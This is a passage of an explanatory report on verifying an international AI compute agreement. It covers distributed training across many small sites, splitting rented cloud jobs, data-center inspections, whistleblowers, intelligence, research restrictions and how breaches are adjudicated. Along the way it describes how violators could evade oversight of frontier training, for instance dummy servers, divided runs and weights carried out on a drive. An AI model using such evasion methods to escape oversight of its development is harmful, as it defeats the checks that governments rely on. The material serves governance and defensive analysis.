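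According to Rahman, the largest published run of this kind, as of May 2026, was Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights trained over the internet. The chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, so slow connections cost little, and compressing the updates about 146-fold did almost no harm to quality. But the run used only $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold, less than 1% of the estimated compute for GPT-5 and a thousandth of that for Grok 4. The model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. (Google's training of Gemini across several data centers was far larger, but it used a few big sites with fast private links.)

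Larger runs are less efficient, mainly because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them wastes some of their progress. Rahman's simulation suggests that reaching $10^{25}$ FLOP with ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as in one data center. It would take two years and $31 million of hardware, spread over 34 sites that are each below MIRI's 16-chip limit. Reaching $10^{26}$ FLOP would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. Small sites don't have enough memory for a large model, so the violator would have to train a small one for far longer than is efficient. The result would be only about as good as a well-designed model trained in one place with $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

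The simulation rests on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so its results for thousands of sites are rough. Parshall's modified version, which assumes faster connections, needs only 298 sites for a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run under a similar memory limit. If that estimate is closer to the truth, such a run is much cheaper than Rahman suggests, and random inspections are less likely to find it.

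Harack and colleagues assume pessimistically in their Oxford report that such training will work with little loss, as a safety margin rather than a forecast. They therefore conclude that an agreement must cover small data centers as well as large ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if the method keeps scaling, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training. It cites a skeptic, Mueller, who argues that governing AI compute would then require total control over distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

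Rahman and Parshall are more optimistic about enforcement. Rahman thinks that a chip registry, whistleblowers and inspections could together keep such training detectable, because training across hundreds of sites takes more chips and people than training at one. Rahman also estimates that capping the memory of unregistered clusters at that of 16 H100s would force a violator to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Parshall finds the number of inspections needed for large runs manageable, though a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP might escape detection.

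On current evidence, training on hundreds of tiny sites is a serious threat to a limit of $10^{24}$ or $10^{25}$ FLOP but a poor way to reach the frontier. A government could do better with fewer, larger sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, less than satellites can reliably detect, yet would have ample memory, and only 20 copies of the model would need to be averaged. Even if the split meant training required 30% more compute, the sites could do about $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days. The hard part would be getting 100,000 chips unnoticed, which is the best reason to prioritize the registry.

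### Rented chips and customer checks

A developer can also rent chips that someone else has properly declared, including chips in another country, without moving any hardware across a border. The developer could split a training run among several cloud providers, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares to money launderers splitting a large payment into sums too small for banks to report. If eight providers each rented out 400 H100s for 90 days, each would see a job of about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, far below the EU's threshold, although the total would reach $10^{25}$.

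Banks have to establish who their customers are, and cloud providers could do the same:

1. The provider confirms the customer's identity and finds out who ultimately owns or controls the company.
2. It records how many chips the customer uses and for how long, which it needs to know anyway for billing.
3. It reports large jobs to an authority at a level well below the legal threshold for training.
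4. The authority adds up the reports from all providers and looks for customers with the same owner.

The last step would expose a divided run, but it works across borders only if national authorities share their reports. The provider does not need to read the customer's code or data. But a customer with a convincing front company could pass the first step, and a provider controlled by a hostile state might not report at all. A low reporting threshold would also cover many ordinary businesses. At $10^{23}$ FLOP, for example, providers would have to report anyone who rented 32 H100s for 90 days.

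In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training certain large models. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. Only two of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would require cloud providers to check who is using their chips, while seven include a register of where chips are.

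## Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence services

A verifier can identify a suspicious building from a registry, an electricity bill or a satellite image, but has to send someone in or hear from someone who works there to learn what is inside. These inspections and reports need little new technology, so they could start before most other checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

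### A data-center inspection, step by step

The nearest thing to a manual comes from Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, who wrote it for American export controls. Together with the tasks that MIRI lists for treaty inspectors, it suggests roughly this procedure:

1. The verifier gives notice, which may be short. The operator sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will escort the inspectors.
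2. On arrival, the inspectors check the escorts' identities and compare the building with its plans. Baker and colleagues suggest visits during construction too, to rule out hidden rooms.
3. They count the servers and read the serial numbers on a random sample. They also have some chips switched on and ask them to prove their identity with their private keys.
4. They examine the seals on cabinets and monitoring devices and compare them with photographs from the last visit. (Nuclear facilities have more than 23,000 such seals, according to Scher and colleagues.)
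5. They audit security, including who can enter, which cables leave the building and how easily a thief could copy the weights.
6. They install or service cameras, so that nobody can remove chips unseen before the next visit. Each camera should be in view of another, which would record any tampering.
7. They report how many chips they verified, what didn't match, how the operator explained it and what should happen next.

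The identity check in the third step matters because labels are easy to fake. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the group had filled a data center with non-working replicas of servers that had already left, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

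A site with 10,000 chips might hold them in 1,250 servers. If a tenth of the servers were dummies, inspectors who tested 29 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% were dummies, they would have to test more than a fifth of the servers to have the same chance.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe cheaper substitutes. An inspector can direct a live video tour from abroad, asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, though faked video is a growing danger. Or the verifier can pick a few chips at random and require the owner to deliver them to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours. This would be only a small nuisance, because operators already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, they replaced about 0.45% a year, which would be 45 chips a year at the site above. But a smuggler might fly a chip back from a neighboring country in time.

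### What inspectors may see

Inspectors can learn a good deal that is unrelated to their inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* deals with this through "managed access". The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a random share of the rooms rather than see them all, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to chemical weapons.

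An AI agreement could copy most of these rules. The exception is access to computers, which chemical inspectors can usually do without but data center inspectors need to examine. The host could still switch off screens and cover proprietary cooling or network equipment, as long as serial numbers and seals stayed visible. Questions about code and weights would have to be answered on a trusted cluster. Scher and colleagues suggest giving foreign inspectors less physical access to the most sensitive sites and relying more on automatic monitoring there.

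### Counting missiles under START

The 1991 START treaty, in force from 1994 to 2009, and its successor, New START, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains how the two countries checked compliance. Under New START, each side gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers with their locations and serial numbers, and could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year to verify it. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could put a separate cover over each warhead, so the inspectors saw how many there were but not how they were built.

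The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their New START inspections in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. The US State Department (2025) reported that Russia had failed to facilitate inspections since 2022, and the department could not certify Russian compliance. The treaty expired in February 2026.

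Inspections therefore depend on continuing political goodwill, and they may stop just when a state most wants them. The two START treaties allowed for this by relying primarily on satellites and other intelligence and using inspections mainly to confirm what each side had declared. An AI agreement could rely less on such intelligence, because small clusters are much harder to see from space than missile silos.

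Monitoring frontier AI would also need many more inspectors than New START did. Russia had about 34 sites open to inspection under that treaty, so 18 visits could cover half of them in a year. If the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips were all in clusters of 10,000, covering half the sites would take about 1,000 visits.

### Iraq's hidden program

The IAEA's inspectors traditionally checked that a state's declared nuclear material was still where it should be. In the 1980s they regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings on the same site that the inspectors didn't visit. Inspectors uncovered the program only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. Avellar and Grunewald blame the failure partly on the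 agency's heavy reliance on mechanical checks of declared facilities.

The IAEA then began to assess each state as a whole, using trade data, scientific publications and satellite images as well as inspections. Since 1997 it has also offered states an Additional Protocol to their safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including research that involves no nuclear material, and let inspectors visit more locations, usually on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also take environmental samples. In 2003, samples from a workshop in Tehran contained particles of enriched uranium even though Iran had renovated the building.

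But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. States negotiating an AI agreement would do better to include access to undeclared sites from the start than to add it after the first hidden project is discovered.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has provided for such access from the beginning. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country, and must give them access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival. Neither the accuser nor the accused may have a national on the inspection team.

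The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and as of June 2026 no state had used its right to request a challenge inspection, according to Scher. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's early years but never requested an inspection. In April 2018 a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people, and the United States responded with air strikes. Greengarden asks why the United States did not request an inspection instead (*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2020). The risk of finding nothing probably deters states, because it would make the accuser look foolish and the accused look innocent. A detailed request may also reveal how the accuser got its information.

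The convention's ordinary work has gone better. *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that member states have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, has handled many lapses successfully, sometimes with only an informal clarification. But SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, recounts that Syria's declared weapons program seemed to have been eliminated by 2016, and that investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Inspectors had again been much better at checking what a state declared than at finding what it left out.

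This record is a reason to monitor AI through a fixed yearly quota of short-notice visits, as in New START. Some visits would go to sites drawn at random and others to undeclared addresses. Because a visit would not require an accusation, it would carry no stigma.

### How software differs from warheads and uranium

A state can't duplicate warheads or uranium at will, and uranium leaves traces that are hard to clean up. But the owner of a model can copy its weights freely, so an inspector who watches one copy being deleted learns nothing about any others. A forbidden training run leaves logs and checkpoints, which the owner can erase. The chips themselves show no sign of whether they were used to train an illegal model or to answer customers' questions.

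In a challenge inspection, the accused state may have five days or more between notice and access. Trucking 1,250 servers away in that time would be conspicuous, and the convention requires the host to start recording vehicles leaving the site soon after the inspectors enter the country. But it exempts departing staff and their private cars from inspection, so an employee could carry out a one-terabyte model on a pocket-sized drive.

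Inspections are better for checking hardware than software, which they check poorly unless the operator has already given the verifier fingerprints of its logs. The operator can still delete the logs, but it then has to explain why it can't produce matching files. The verifier has no fingerprints for undeclared work, and the best remaining evidence may be what people remember.

### Whom a whistleblower can tell

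An employee who discovers a violation could report it to the company, a national regulator or an international verifier. Current laws protect some reports made to companies and national regulators.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without such duties who noticed a hidden training run would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

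Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. A federal bill of May 2025 would protect AI workers across the US, but it appears not to have become law.

None of these laws was written for reports to a foreign government or a treaty body. An American who gave an international inspector a developer's confidential code might face prosecution. An agreement would therefore have to require each member to legalize such reports, within agreed limits. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees could describe a violation in general terms and tell the verifier where to look, without handing over models, data or code.

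Rewards could also encourage whistleblowing. Scher reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information helps it collect, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money and three whistleblowers received $83 million. A treaty body may have no fines to share, so its members would have to finance a reward fund. To discourage false accusations, the fund should pay only after investigators confirm a report.

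### When the employer is the state

Legal protection does little for whistleblowers if the government that grants it is also running the forbidden project. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's secret nuclear weapons work in 1986, was abducted by Israeli agents and spent 18 years in prison. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but the whistleblowers first have to get a message out. A government can watch their homes and tamper with their computers, which defeats the usual tools for anonymous communication.

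Baker and colleagues propose that the state send relevant employees to regular private meetings in a building that the verifier has secured. All meetings last the same length of time, so nobody can tell who talked. Employees also see the parts of the official declarations that cover their own work, so someone who has never heard of a secret project may still notice that the declared number of chips for a training run is wrong. The state could send impostors or leave people out, so the verifier would check the list of employees against publications and social media, and test whether the visitors know what their jobs require.

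These meetings could double as interviews, in which people may reveal something unintentionally. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff. The main difficulty is that people may be afraid to talk. Before the 2003 war, many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to UN inspectors without a government witness or a tape recorder. Polygraphs are no solution, because scientists have not established that the tests work reliably for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

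### How secrecy falls as a team grows

Suppose that each of $n$ people who know about a forbidden project has a probability $p$ of revealing it within a year, and that each decides independently. The probability that the project stays secret for the year is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers on several models, which gives some realistic team sizes. The values of $p$ are only illustrative.

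| People who know | Comparable team | Still secret after a year if $p$ = 1% | If $p$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A small, hand-picked group | 82% | 98% |
| 85 | Core contributors to GPT-4 | 43% | 92% |
| 287 | All named contributors to GPT-4 | 6% | 75% |
| 1,254 | All named contributors to Google's first Gemini models | Less than 0.001% | 29% |

The lists probably leave out many people who would notice signs of a large project, such as construction workers and chip suppliers. On these figures, such a project looks almost impossible to hide if people are even slightly inclined to talk.

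The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that each person's chance of talking is independent of everyone else's. Colleagues on a secret project have passed the same vetting, live under the same surveillance and fear the same punishment. Suppose there is a 50% chance that security is so tight that nobody can talk, and a 50% chance that each person has a 2% probability of talking. The average probability per person is still 1%, but a project of 287 people now has a 50% chance of staying secret, instead of the 6% it would have under independence, and adding another thousand people would barely change that.

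History supports the pessimistic version. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. If 10,000 people had each had an independent 0.01% chance of exposing it every year, it would have had about one chance in three million of lasting 15 years. (Many of the staff knew only their own part of the work, which is another way to keep $n$ small.)

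Automation could also reduce a project's staff to a few managers and technicians if AI systems do most of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems to refuse illegal work and report it. A violator could remove this behavior, but whoever carried out the removal could report the violation.

### Intelligence services

Spying doesn't require a state's consent, so it continues when the state expels inspectors. Intelligence services can intercept messages, recruit insiders and trace payments for chips or engineers. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of finding them itself. The START treaties protected some intelligence gathering by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites.

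Intelligence is hard to use to convince other governments. If a government publishes an intercepted call, the target learns which line to stop using, but if it withholds the call, other states have to take the accusation on trust, and they have reason to be wary. In February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying heavily on an informant who had made the story up.

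A tip is more useful if inspectors can use it to decide where to look, because everyone can then examine the evidence they find. In 1992 the IAEA's own samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The United States then showed the agency's board satellite photographs of two sites that appeared to store undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit the sites, but by then the suspicion was based on more than the United States' word.

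An intelligence service that hacks into an AI developer's computers to check for violations can also steal the model weights, and the developer can't know which it came for. States are therefore unlikely to tolerate such hacking, even if they agree to tolerate each other's satellites. Better security against theft will also make it harder for states to learn about each other's AI development by hacking.

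### The hard case: restrictions on research

The MIRI draft treaty's restrictions on AI research would be far harder to monitor than its limits on training, because many useful experiments need only a few chips. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help, but doesn't settle which research should be illegal. The list has four groups, and Scher orders the mechanisms within each by priority, using an informal judgment of costs and benefits rather than scores.

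| Target | Number of mechanisms | Listed first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Small, loyal teams |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | AI-assisted review of their code | Work done off the monitored systems |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Hidden chips |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AI that can automate AI research | No reliable way to show what a model can't do |

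Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One is a public order from a country's leader to obey the treaty and report violations. Others include sting operations, in which agents offer researchers illegal work, and full-time auditors like those the US nuclear regulator has stationed at power plants since 1978.

Scher regards whistleblowers and intelligence as the most promising ways to find covert projects. MIRI considers whistleblower protection an easy gain because it needs no technical development. For declared organizations, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI reviewer would read all the code and tell inspectors only that a certain program appears to contain a forbidden method. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the reviewer had received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

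Reviewing large training runs is perhaps the most useful measure for the resources it requires. A group might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit, and most large clusters would be monitored. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a declared run, they could ask where it came from. These reviews would not stop a group that also had a large hidden cluster.

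The measures in the catalog would considerably restrict privacy and scientific freedom. They include monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure offices without personal devices, registration of research plans and official review of papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The United States has precedents for secrecy, such as the law that classifies nuclear weapon designs by default. But AI research overlaps with ordinary software and statistics much more than bomb design overlaps with ordinary physics, so a vague rule would catch many harmless projects.

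If violators are rare, even an accurate monitor would flag mostly innocent people. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers in the tens of thousands. Suppose there are 20,000, of whom 20 break the rules, and that a monitor catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 18 violators and about 200 innocent researchers. An agreement would therefore need to give flagged researchers a right to appeal, and to require a second, confidential review before any of them lost a job or had their home searched.

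Criminal penalties might deter much frontier research without such surveillance. Scher estimates, speculatively, that a ban would cut the effort devoted to this research to 1–10% of its former level, because most people and companies obey the law. The remaining effort could still matter if AI systems did the research. Monitoring these systems would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but they are easy to copy, and a small one may run on a home computer.

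## Who runs the checks and decides that a rule was broken

Registries, sensors, inspectors and informants all produce evidence. States also have to agree on who may collect it, who decides whether it shows a breach, and who can block either step.

### Four ways to organize the checks

States could inspect each other directly or set up an international agency to do it. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an agency that audits national regulators and leaves those regulators to oversee companies. The loosest option is a network of national institutes that share results.

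| Arrangement | Who gains access | Who pays | How soon it could begin | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States check each other | The rival's inspectors and devices | Each state, for its own checks | About two years, if New START is a guide | The state under inspection |
| An agency inspects | Staff from many countries | All members, on an agreed scale | Several years | The host state; a divided governing board |
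| An agency certifies regulators | National regulators; the agency audits their work | Each state for its regulator, members for the agency | Six months to agree on the structure, in Trager and colleagues' plan | A government that keeps its regulator weak; a divided board |
| A network shares results | Nobody new | Each institute's government | Already running | Any member, by withholding results |

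Direct checks suit two rivals that trust no third party. The United States and Russia started inspections under New START in 2011, two years after negotiations began, but they already had 15 years of practice under START. Harack and colleagues expect verifying states to prefer direct checks because the information is more reliable. States under inspection are likely to prefer an intermediary that helps protect their secrets. Direct checks become unwieldy as more states join, since ten states that all inspect one another need 90 inspection arrangements. They also provide no neutral judge. Two states can discuss a disputed finding in a joint commission, but neither can outvote the other.

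An agency needs only one inspectorate, however many members it has. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues for a dedicated AI institution by analogy with the IAEA, and notes that China formally proposed one in July 2025. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962, nine years after President Eisenhower suggested the agency and five years after it opened. Its inspection work now costs roughly €150 million a year, about the price of 5,000 H100 chips, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

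Secrecy is a bigger problem. According to Trager and colleagues, some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and a state with a weaker AI industry might use an AI monitoring body in the same way. Control of the governing board is also contentious. The IAEA reserves seats for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI. Such a rule would probably persuade the leading AI states to join, but it would also give them a vote on findings about themselves.

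The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a board can stop an abusive inspection without giving any single state a veto. Its 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to cancel a challenge inspection by a three-quarters majority.

The existing network of AI institutes has no power to give orders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes to change that. Above a compute threshold, developers would undergo internationally overseen audits of their models, security and governance. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* explains that development would pause if AI safety institutes determined that the risks had become unacceptable. That is a very large power for institutes that still depend largely on companies' consent and whose network has no Chinese member.

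### Certifying regulators instead of companies

Trager and colleagues borrow their model mainly from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. Governments then act on them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for instance, can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short.

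An International AI Organization would check that each country's law contained the agreed standards and that its AI regulator could enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, already does something similar. It sends experts from member states to assess other members, and it rates 11 practical outcomes so that a government can't pass just by having good laws.

In the system Trager and colleagues sketch, regulators would license models trained with more than about $10^{24}$ FLOP, companies that train with more than a set amount of compute, and data centers with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Code and weights would stay with the home regulator. A country that couldn't afford its own technical agency could ask the international organization to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to punish those companies itself.

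The plan called for states to agree on the structure of the proposed organization within six months of a summit, starting with a small group if necessary. They might not need a treaty, since states set up the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe without one. More than three years later, the proposed organization still does not exist.

Certification may well not be enough between rival states. The plan covers only civilian AI, which leaves out a state's military and intelligence systems, the ones a rival would worry about most. Regulators may also be lenient with their own country's companies. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA, which had approved it. They could act on their own because the crash was public, but a dangerous model that a company uses internally may cause no public incident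 to alert foreign regulators.

One remedy is to give the agency information that doesn't come from the regulator it is auditing. Trager and colleagues suggest that the agency could track who owns AI chips and where the chips are. Belfield (2025) likewise proposes, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, that an international agency harmonize and monitor national rules, backed by a separate agreement to limit the spread of advanced chips. If a regulator reported five large data centers but the chip records indicated eight, the agency would know to ask about the other three.

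### From an odd reading to a finding

Much of the evidence will be ambiguous. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a company declares a 90-day run on 10,000 chips at 20% utilization, but the power readings suggest 40%. Baker and colleagues describe five responses, each more severe than the last:

1. **Clarification.** The verifier asks the company to explain. Perhaps the software wastes power. A permanent commission of experts from both sides helps here, because it can raise a question without making an accusation.
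2. **Focused investigation.** The verifier examines this cluster more closely than it could afford to examine every cluster. It might repeat more of the declared run, measure how much power that takes and interview technicians. (The IAEA sometimes recounts a facility's whole stock of nuclear material.) The cost and nuisance give operators a reason to keep good records.
3. **More intrusive checks.** The two sides let the compliance tests reveal more than a pass or fail. People may then examine the declarations directly, starting with the company's own employees. As a last resort, the verifier's staff read the code, which ends its confidentiality.
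4. **Precautionary pause.** In an extreme case, the verifier demands that the company switch off the cluster during the investigation.
5. **Partial penalty.** Without full proof, the enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or impose all of it with some probability. Otherwise a violator could commit many small, ambiguous breaches that added up to a serious one.

These steps need deadlines, because a hidden run continues while the two sides exchange letters. In the example, the undeclared half of the work is about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP a day and would pass the EU's threshold on day 58. If the verifier noticed the discrepancy after two weeks, it would have about six weeks to complete the first three steps, and could allow one week for clarification and two for each of the others. A pause on day 49 would then come before the threshold, but would keep the run below it only if the company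 had no undeclared chips on which to finish.

It would be sensible to let technical staff take the first two steps on their own authority and to require a vote of the governing board for a pause. Partial penalties are the hardest step to defend, since an honest company with poor records might be punished for something it did not do.

### How evidence combines

Suppose three checks each catch half of all violations, and each works or fails independently of the others. The probability that at least one catches a given violation is

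$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^3 = 0.875$$

This holds only if all three checks apply to the same violation. If one covers declared clusters, another covers rented chips and the third covers hidden sites, a violator has to evade only one and escapes half the time.

A shared flaw also lowers the total. Imagine a 20% chance that a violator has found a trick that defeats all three checks, such as a way to compromise the computers that analyze their data. To keep each check's overall success rate at 50%, assume that it catches 62.5% of violations when the trick isn't available. Together the checks then catch

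$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.375^3) \approx 0.76$$

and no number of additional checks with the same flaw could raise this above 80%.

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification: chip features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each could verify compliance on its own if fully built. Some layers share weaknesses, however. Network taps and sensors both rely on trusted clusters to analyze sensitive data, and a government that frightens its engineers into silence defeats both whistleblowing and interviews. A power sensor and a whistleblower share few weaknesses, so a verifier that has a power sensor would probably gain more from a whistleblower than from a second sensor.

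Harack and colleagues make a similar case for monitoring hardware in several ways at once, since a violator would have to falsify every stream of data consistently. But they warn that combining cryptographic systems can create new failures. For example, a verifier may need the key to a chip's network traffic to check records of that traffic. If the chip also used that key to prove its identity, someone else who received the key could impersonate the chip. Using a separate key for each purpose avoids this problem.

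False alarms from the three checks also combine. The table assumes that 5 of 100 operators are cheating and that each check wrongly flags 5% of honest operators.

| When the verifier raises an alarm | Violations caught | Honest operators flagged | Expected result among 100 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one check fails | 87.5% | 14% | 4.4 cheats caught, 13.5 honest operators flagged |
| At least two checks fail | 50% | 0.7% | 2.5 cheats caught, 0.7 honest operators flagged |
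| All three checks fail | 12.5% | 0.01% | 0.6 cheats caught, almost no honest operators flagged |

If a single failed check were enough to establish a breach, about three-quarters of those found in breach would be innocent. A single failure should therefore lead only to a request for clarification or a focused investigation. A formal finding should rest on at least two kinds of evidence that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

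### What a false accusation costs

A mistaken pause is expensive. At $2 per H100-hour, the price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, 10,000 idle chips cost $480,000 a day, or about $14 million over 30 days. With 200,000 chips, the 30-day cost is $288 million. The company also loses a month to its competitors, which gives their governments a motive to accuse it. Intrusive checks create another motive, because an accuser might hope to see the company's code.

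Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can consider making a state pay for a challenge inspection if that state abused its right to request one. An AI agreement could add a fund to compensate companies that were wrongly told to pause. However, states are already too reluctant to request challenge inspections, and the risk of having to pay could deter them further. It might be better for the agency's own staff to open investigations, using tips from governments. The staff have less to gain from a false accusation, and a state can supply a tip without staking its reputation on the result.

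### Whose breach it is

If inspectors find a forbidden training run at a private company, they need to know whether the government was behind it. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state answers for its own agencies, for people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. It isn't automatically responsible for what a private company does, but it can breach a separate duty if it knows about harmful activity on its territory and does nothing. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the damage that mines in its waters had done to two British warships. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, although it did not establish who had laid them.

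Proving what a government knew can take years. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 avoids much of this difficulty by making states responsible for private companies' space activities as well as their own, and by requiring states to authorize and supervise what the companies do. An AI agreement could copy this rule, but a government that discovered a violation by one of its companies would then have a reason to hide it.

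A government's reaction is probably a better test of who is responsible for a breach. The verifier would tell the government what it had found and give it, say, 30 days to respond. If the government opened the site, secured the chips and started a prosecution, the other states would hold the company responsible. If it stalled, they would hold the government responsible. Some evidence would implicate the state from the outset, such as public funding, military guards or an order to the local utility to falsify its records.

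It is easier to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer broke a rule if each has its own duties. In Trager and colleagues' scheme, data-center operators must account for the chips they buy, refuse unlicensed developers and projects, protect models against theft, and report customers who train frontier models. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days and says it is simulating the weather, but trains a language model. If the provider checked the customer's license and correctly reported 900,000 chip-days, the customer broke the rule. If the provider's bills show 900,000 chip-days but its report shows 450,000, the provider broke a rule whatever the customer was doing. If both report the same false figure, they may be colluding, or the provider may have copied the customer's figure without checking it. Investigators would need the provider's internal messages or testimony from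 one of its employees to tell which happened.

The customer, the provider and the data center may be in three different countries. The simplest rule would make the country that hosts the data center responsible for access to the chips, and the developer's home country responsible for the developer's license and declarations.

### Referral to the Security Council

Nuclear inspectors report to the IAEA's director general, who informs the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The board, not the inspectors, decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. If it finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct it and reports it to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council. The council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorize force. Either decision needs nine of the council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia,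 the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

Referral is slow even when it leads to sanctions. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. In those four years and four months, the 10,000 chips of the earlier example could have completed 17 training runs of 90 days each. Referral can also produce no result. In 2011 the board voted to report Syria over a suspected secret reactor, with Russia and China voting against, and the council took no action.

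Trager and colleagues call referral to the UN Security Council highly politicized and too slow for AI. The veto would be an even bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. The permanent members all have nuclear weapons and share an interest in stopping others from getting them, and the inspections required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty apply only to states without such weapons. AI inspections would mainly target the United States and China, which are home to most frontier developers, and either country could veto any measure against itself. The permanent members do share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from small groups and weaker states, so referral might work against a terrorist group or a minor power, but not against the United States or China.

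A veto stops the council from acting, but it doesn't cancel the agency's finding, and other states can still respond to it. They can also move the decision to another body. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Seven months later, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to give the convention's inspectorate that task.

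Another possibility is to make sanctions automatic after a complaint unless the Security Council votes to stop them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, unless the council voted to keep them suspended, so a single permanent member could restore the sanctions with its veto but could not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Iran, Russia and China rejected them as invalid. The permanent members had accepted this arrangement for sanctions on Iran, but the United States and China seem much less likely to accept it for sanctions on themselves.

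### Should the UN regulate at all?

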